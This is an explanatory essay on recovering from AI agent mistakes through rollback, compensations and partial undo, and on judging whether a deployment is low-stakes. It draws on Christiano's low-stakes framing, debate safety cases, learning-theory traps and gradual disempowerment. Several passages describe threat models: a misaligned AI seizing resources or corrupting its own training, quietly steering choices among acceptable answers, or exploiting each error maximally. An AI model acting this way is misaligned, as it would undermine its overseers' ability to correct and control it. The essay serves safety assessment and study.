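Sometimes the cheapest solution is to leave the mistake in the history and correct its present effects, as with the six wrong box sizes.

Zhai and colleagues' figures suggest that repairing forward works for an agent when the new instruction only adds something, such as inviting another team to an event. In those cases, repairing forward scored 3.63 out of 5 and their rollback rule scored 3.60. When the instruction imposed a new limit, such as a lower budget, repairing forward scored 1.92 and the rule scored 2.72, because earlier actions had already broken the limit.

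An agent that is already stuck seems to gain more from returning to a checkpoint than from carrying on. *AgentRewind* took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and made two identical copies of each. The agent recovered in 8% of the copies where it could only continue, and in 30% of those where it could return to a checkpoint.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe recovering from an interruption by finishing the remaining steps. If a bank's computer crashes halfway through paying interest on thousands of accounts, it makes more sense to pay the remaining accounts than to take back the interest already paid. This approach requires that every remaining step eventually succeed when retried.

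### When a compensation fails

A compensating action can fail like any other action. A refund may go to a closed account, or a cancellation program may need a file that no longer exists. Retrying often produces the same error, and the system can then neither finish the task nor undo it.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second compensation that works differently, such as a bank transfer when a card refund fails. Otherwise a person has to fix the problem and let the system continue. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, because the saga locks no data while it waits, so other work can go on.

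RAC's printed procedure stops at the first failed compensation and reports the error. If it is cancelling a car, a hotel and a flight in that order and the car company refuses, the hotel and flight stay booked. An operator would do better to go on to cancel the bookings that don't depend on the car, and keep a list of what remains booked.

A missing compensation can be worse than a failed one. If RAC finds no counteraction for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text on a screen, also have no counteraction, and an error for each would disrupt normal use. But RAC treats an email tool without an "unsend" command the same way, so it can skip twelve emails to suppliers and still finish its rollback without an error. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide such cases in future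 versions. Until then, an operator should list the harmless tools and treat every other tool without a counteraction as irreversible.

### Preventing effects from happening twice

A restored agent can repeat an outside effect, such as an order for labels. *AgentRewind* avoids repeating actions from before the checkpoint by copying their results from its log. It does not prevent the agent from repeating actions it took after the checkpoint.

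When a re-run would change what the machine sent to the outside world, Retro prompts a person to choose between ignoring the difference, resending the message and resolving the matter by hand. Resending is safe for some requests, such as looking up a web address, but not for most payments.

RAC's automatic retries carry the same risk if a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost. Before restarting an agent, the operator should therefore compare the log of outside effects with what the bank or supplier has received.

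### A partial undo on day 20

Returning completely to the old codes would take the wholesaler an estimated 85 hours, 72 of them spent getting the suppliers to switch back. The wholesaler can avoid most of this work by restoring the codes inside the company and leaving the suppliers' labels as they are.

It first pauses the agent, saves the present catalogue and copies the table of old and new codes to a place where it won't expire. Only the codes are wrong. The agent has also corrected prices since day 1, and staff have added 30 products, so restoring the whole catalogue from day 1 would destroy good work. The wholesaler chooses a method for each item:

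| Item | What the wholesaler does |
|---|---|
| 2,000 product codes | Write back each old code if the product still has the code the agent gave it, and send the exceptions to a clerk |
| 30 products added since day 1 | Give them unused codes in the old style |
| Stock count | Move it to the old codes |
| Three programs | Switch them back, then run the sales report again |
| The buyer's spreadsheet | Replace the codes before the buyer uploads it |
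| Suppliers' labels | Keep them and translate them when boxes arrive |

The two lists share some numbers, such as 4410, which is blue paint on one and masking tape on the other, so the scanner can't translate every label from its number alone. The wholesaler can set it to treat labels from the twelve suppliers as new and to show the product's name for a clerk to confirm, since some boxes may still have old labels. The scanner then prints a sticker with the old code for the warehouse staff. Boxes with new labels that are already on the shelves need stickers too.

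With invented figures, the partial undo takes 26 hours instead of 85: 1 for the codes, 12 for the programs and the data entered in them, 8 to build the translation, 3 for boxes on the shelves and 2 to inform the suppliers. If the stickers then take 40 minutes a week, the partial undo takes less time in total for about 88 weeks, and by then most suppliers will have needed new labels anyway. The wholesaler has to keep the table until the last box with a new label is gone.

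Before changing the real catalogue, the wholesaler rehearses the undo on copies of the catalogue and the three programs, with outgoing emails, orders and payments switched off. Staff process one day's orders and scan a box from each of the twelve suppliers, though the rehearsal can't show how a supplier will react. No published tests seem to measure how well such rehearsals predict the real undo. The paired copies in *AgentRewind* suggest that when two methods look equally good, the operator can try both from the same state and compare the results.

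After the real undo, the wholesaler checks for two kinds of failure:

- To find remaining errors, it compares every restored code with the table, searches the programs and shared files for new codes, and picks some test orders.
- To find lost work, it confirms that the 30 added products and the corrected prices are still there, and that each product has the same number of items in stock as just before the undo.

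A search for new codes will also find legitimate old codes with the same numbers, so it has to compare the product as well as the number. The wholesaler should repeat the checks after the buyer's next upload and before the agent starts again. The agent's instructions and stored notes also need to list the old codes as current, or the agent may bring the new codes back in its next correction.

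## Judging whether the deployment is still low-stakes

Before the wholesaler starts its agent again, the owner has to decide how closely to supervise it. If a handful of the agent's decisions can't do much harm, the owner can let it work and correct mistakes as they turn up. If a single decision can do lasting damage, somebody has to prevent that mistake, which takes far more effort.

The first kind of situation is the low-stakes setting Paul Christiano described in 2021, in which people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The setting excludes any AI that could quickly take control of resources or corrupt its own training, because retraining would come too late.

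Christiano wanted a simpler problem to work on. Developers normally have to worry that an AI will meet situations unlike those in its training and handle them badly. In a low-stakes setting, they can train it on those situations as they arise. If the wholesaler starts selling garden furniture, for example, the agent may enter wrong box sizes for a week, until training on the corrected entries takes effect. That week's mistakes do little harm, so the developers need a good way to rate ordinary decisions but don't have to foresee every rare one.

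### How delay and damage combine

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the AI makes.
- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can matter. It is the difference in value between the best and worst choice, assuming that the AI does what people want in every later decision.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision takes effect.

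The goal is to lose at most O(ρk√T) compared with an aligned system, one that does what people want throughout. The O means "up to a constant factor", which the examples here set to 1.

The total loss is the sum of the losses from single decisions. Suppose three correct decisions would be worth 100 euros. If the AI makes the first decision and an aligned system makes the other two, the result is worth 97 euros. If the AI makes the first two, the result is worth 96 euros, and it is still worth 96 if the AI makes all three. The three decisions therefore lose 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 euros. No single loss can be more than ρ, so even an AI that nobody ever corrects loses at most ρT over T decisions.

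With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the calculation is:

1. √T is 1,000.
2. ρk√T is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.
3. Without any correction, the loss could reach ρT = 1,000,000, ten times as much.

If people take ten times as long to notice harm, so that k is 1,000, the target also rises to 1,000,000 and the advantage disappears. In general, the target is better than no correction only if T is greater than k².

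Mathematicians have proved tighter limits for some simpler learning problems. *Online Strongly Convex Optimization with Unknown Delays* (2021) shows that if feedback always arrives k decisions late, the loss can stay within about √(kT). For T = 1,000,000, that is 10,000 when k = 100 and about 32,000 when k = 1,000, so some of the advantage would remain with the longer delay. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar limit that depends on the total delay over all decisions, so a few slow discoveries would matter little if people noticed most mistakes quickly.

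These proofs require "convex" losses, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for them but can't prove it, so the formula helps identify which factors matter but can't be relied on to make predictions about a real agent.

Christiano's argument also assumes that training rates every decision correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of decisions the AI still gets wrong because the training signal is imperfect. If ε′ is 1% and k is 100, then after a million decisions the second term adds 10,000 to the first term's 100,000. After 100 million decisions, the two terms are equal at a million each. Beyond that point the second term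 is larger, and retraining more often does not reduce it.

The wholesaler can't retrain its agent's model, so its k is the time it takes somebody to notice a mistake and prevent the next one with a new instruction, permission or check. Changing an instruction has no mathematical guarantee, but delay and damage still multiply in much the same way.

### Undoable doesn't mean low-stakes

An irreversible action can be low-stakes, such as sending an email with a slightly wrong delivery date. A reversible action can also be high-stakes. Suppose an agent that runs once a day sets every price to one cent at midnight. Anyone could restore the prices in a minute, but the agent won't make another decision for 24 hours. If the wholesaler has to honour the orders that arrive in the meantime, that decision was high-stakes.

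A decision, including a decision to do nothing, is low-stakes if little value would be lost for good, provided everybody behaves sensibly afterwards. This is different from saying that each action can be undone, which means only that a way back exists.

The wholesaler's product codes show how different the two can be. Suppose the new codes were a mistake from the start, and an aligned agent would have known this and gone back at once. The estimated 252 hours needed to go back on day 35 then divide up as follows:

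| Decision | Hours it added |
|---|---|
| Replacing all 2,000 codes | 1 |
| Letting a program switch to the new codes | 4 for each of 3 programs |
| Letting a supplier print the new codes | 6 for each of 12 suppliers |
| Letting the saved table expire | 167 |

The agent's largest action, on day 1, contributed the least to irreversibility, because an aligned agent could have reversed it the next day with an hour's work. A reviewer who looked only at how much each action changed would have worried about that one most.

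### A threshold or a steady slope

Harm from many small decisions can build up in two ways, and they call for different precautions.

Suppose an agent pays bills of 50 euros each from an account that holds 40,000 euros and has to cover 30,000 euros in wages on Friday. The first 200 bills leave exactly enough. The 201st leaves the account 50 euros short, and if nobody can top it up in time, the bank rejects the whole payroll.

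A sensible agent could still have avoided the loss by stopping after the 200th payment, so the 201st caused all of it. The decision to make that payment was high-stakes, though it looked exactly like the others. Deleting the second of two copies of a file is the same kind of step. Correcting the agent afterwards is too late, and checking the size of each payment doesn't help, so somebody has to know how close the account is to the threshold.

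In other cases, each decision adds the same amount to the loss. Suppose the agent hides ten products a day from the catalogue, and each one costs the wholesaler 100 euros in customers who never return. If the owner notices and stops the agent after 10 working days, the loss is 10,000 euros. After 60 days, it is 60,000. Every decision stays small, as in Quinn's puzzle, so the total loss depends on how soon somebody notices. These two totals are ρk in Christiano's formula, with ρ = 100 euros and k = 100 or 600 decisions.

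An operator often can't tell beforehand whether damage will build up gradually or come from a few large failures. In the document-editing tests, a few such failures caused most of what looked like a slow decline.

### Is the low-stakes problem already solved?

Christiano warned that a low-stakes world could still be very dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, things can get worse one piece at a time if people can't understand what the AI is doing.

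A commenter on his post later argued that existing techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, even without anything close to a formal proof. As evidence, they noted that many accounts of AI risk now rely on abrupt, irreversible change. Another commenter suggested that the slow deterioration may already have happened, because most people don't understand what AI is doing and those who control it don't object.

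The first commenter may be right about decisions people can easily judge. But Buhl and colleagues tried to write a full safety argument for one low-stakes deployment and concluded that the argument was not strong with the techniques available in 2025. They had no robust way to show that a model was trying its best during training, and they expected systematic errors by human judges to be among the hardest problems.

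Another gap remains even if all the AI's answers are acceptable. *Unexploitable search* points out that many tasks have several correct solutions, and a misaligned AI could choose among them for its own purposes over time. Suppose three suppliers offer paint at the same price and quality, and the agent always picks the same one. A reviewer rating each order separately would find no mistake, but after two years the other suppliers may have stopped dealing with the wholesaler, which then has to accept whatever price the remaining one asks.

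### Counting the mistakes a disaster would need

Buhl and colleagues' deployment is a useful model for an assessor because it is built to be low-stakes. An AI agent does research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They argue that it is safe in three steps:

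1. Work out Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, such as a false paper that passes every check.
2. Estimate how many actions the agent takes between resets and what share of them are bad.
3. Show that the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions before the next reset.

They assume the worst about each error, namely that the agent uses it as harmfully as it can.

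Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, each with a 0.1% chance of being an error, and Z is 5. The agent then makes one error per period on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of five or more in a period is about 0.4%. If the resets fail and errors carry over, the average after ten periods is ten errors, and the chance of at least five is about 97%, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

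Resets don't remove every risk. Buhl and colleagues mention papers that contain nothing false but slightly mislead readers over a long period. They also warn that training during the deployment could make the agent more capable, so it would need fewer bad actions to do the same harm.

The wholesaler can't reset its business every evening, since today's catalogue is the starting point for tomorrow's. Z can also fall without any change in the agent. On day 2, a wrong code takes a minute to correct. Once twelve suppliers print from the catalogue, the same error may end up on thousands of labels. A deployment that started out low-stakes may therefore no longer be low-stakes, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

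### Traps

Learning theorists study states from which no later learning can recover. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a state a trap and gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, an agent earns one point a round as long as it chooses action A, but if it ever chooses B, it earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. In the second, the effects of A and B are swapped.

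An agent that doesn't know which of the two worlds it is in has no safe way to find out. It can't learn from its mistakes, because the first one is permanent. Whatever rule it follows, its losses in at least one of the two worlds will grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that somebody resets the agent regularly. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent already in a trap gets a perfect score under that comparison, because every choice open to it is equally bad.

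Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that low average loss is the wrong goal when some mistakes are final. They aim instead to make the total chance of a catastrophe approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions is right 99.9% of the time, but that average doesn't make up for a fatal surgical error among the 1,000.

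Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never step into a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts on its own only when the action is safe under every explanation it still considers plausible. If the agent plans about 10,000 rounds ahead and all constants are 1, the loss stays within about 1,000 points, and the agent asks for help about ten times. The real constants could be far larger, and the proof covers only a limited number of possible worlds.

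Plaut and colleagues extended this idea to worlds in which the agent never sees the same situation twice. The agent asks a mentor when a situation differs too much from those it knows, and it needs help less often over time. But the guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With one number, it limits the loss over a million decisions to about 32,000, again with constants of 1. With ten numbers, the limit is about 530,000, which is not much better than the million the agent could lose without a guarantee.

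The advisor also has to recognize the trap. Nobody at the wholesaler realized that the expiry of the saved table was a trap, so asking a manager on day 30 might not have helped. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor, and an agent that learns perfectly from its mentor will also learn any blind spot the mentor has.

If a few decisions could lead to a trap, those decisions would matter too much for the setting to be low-stakes. But a low-stakes setting could still contain a trap that takes thousands of small steps to reach.

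### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025 that whole societies could end up in such a trap, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, vote and take part. As AI takes over these roles, people may lose influence over all three, and losing influence over one can weaken their influence over the others. They call this gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

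*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) splits "permanent" into two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have lost every realistic way of getting it back. People who delegate decisions but can still change the rules meet neither condition. The same difference separates a business that uses an agent every day from one that can no longer manage without it.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI earns. He expects the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment to depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and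 respond, with help from AI.

One of the proposal's defenders answers in *Also very rough response* that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say over it. Another commenter in the same discussion replies that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered it.

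Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, similarly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the decline worse and leaving out strikes, protests and political movements that could slow or reverse it. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the recent contract disputes over AI in the creative industries, though he says the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance makes an uninterrupted decline less likely, but it doesn't ensure that people regain their influence.

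*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that the process might be visible early, when people compete with others who use AI. This will probably happen before they compete with independent AI agents. The study focuses on whether people end up with a distorted picture of reality, or with values and actions that aren't really their own, rather than on deference to AI as such. Each person's reliance may be harmless, but the study treats gradual disempowerment as a more lasting and structural problem.

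Davidson's argument about time seems right as long as people can notice the decline before the means of reversing it disappear. The wholesaler had thirty days, a simple fix and every reason to use it, and still missed the deadline. A society has far more people watching, but it has no saved copy and no agreed person to decide when to go back. Nobody has good evidence on whether a society would notice the decline before losing the means to reverse it.

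### Four questions for an assessor

Nobody can measure ρ exactly for a real business, but an assessor can ask four questions that have factual answers. The table shows what the wholesaler might have found on day 14, using invented figures.

| Question | Where to look | Answer on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it take to notice a mistake and correct it? | Dates of past mistakes, trials with planted ones | Up to 14 days |
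| Which undo window closes next? | Expiry dates, calls to suppliers | Suppliers start printing tomorrow |
| How fast is the cost of going back growing? | Repeated estimates, other people's plans | About 7 hours of work a day |
| When did somebody last restore the system successfully? | Records of test restores | Day 2, before any program switched |

The assessor should consider the first two answers together, because a mistake is recoverable only if somebody can notice it, correct the agent and finish undoing it before the next window closes. Here that could take more than 14 days, and the wholesaler has one day. The assessor should base the estimate on a slow case rather than the average.

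Multiplying the first answer by the third gives a rough estimate of the extra work an unnoticed mistake could cause. Fourteen days at 7 hours a day is 98 hours, more than twice the 40-hour limit suggested earlier. This estimate covers only steady growth, so the assessor also has to look for thresholds, such as the table's expiry.

The date of the last restore test means little without a list of what has changed since. The test on day 2 showed that the old codes could be loaded into the catalogue, but the stock program switched to the new codes on day 3, so the test doesn't show whether that program would still work after a restore.

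By these answers, the product codes are not low-stakes on day 14. The wholesaler could change that by asking the suppliers to wait three weeks, renewing the table and running a new test restore. It could also have a clerk check test orders every day to catch mix-ups sooner. If the assessor can't get an answer to one of the questions, it is safer to treat that part of the work as high-stakes until somebody finds out.

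The rest of the agent's work doesn't need the same treatment. Corrections to product descriptions may well be low-stakes if customers report errors within days and every old version is saved. The owner should ask the four questions separately for each kind of work, and ask them again whenever a new group starts using the results, the agent gets a new permission, or a saved copy is about to expire.
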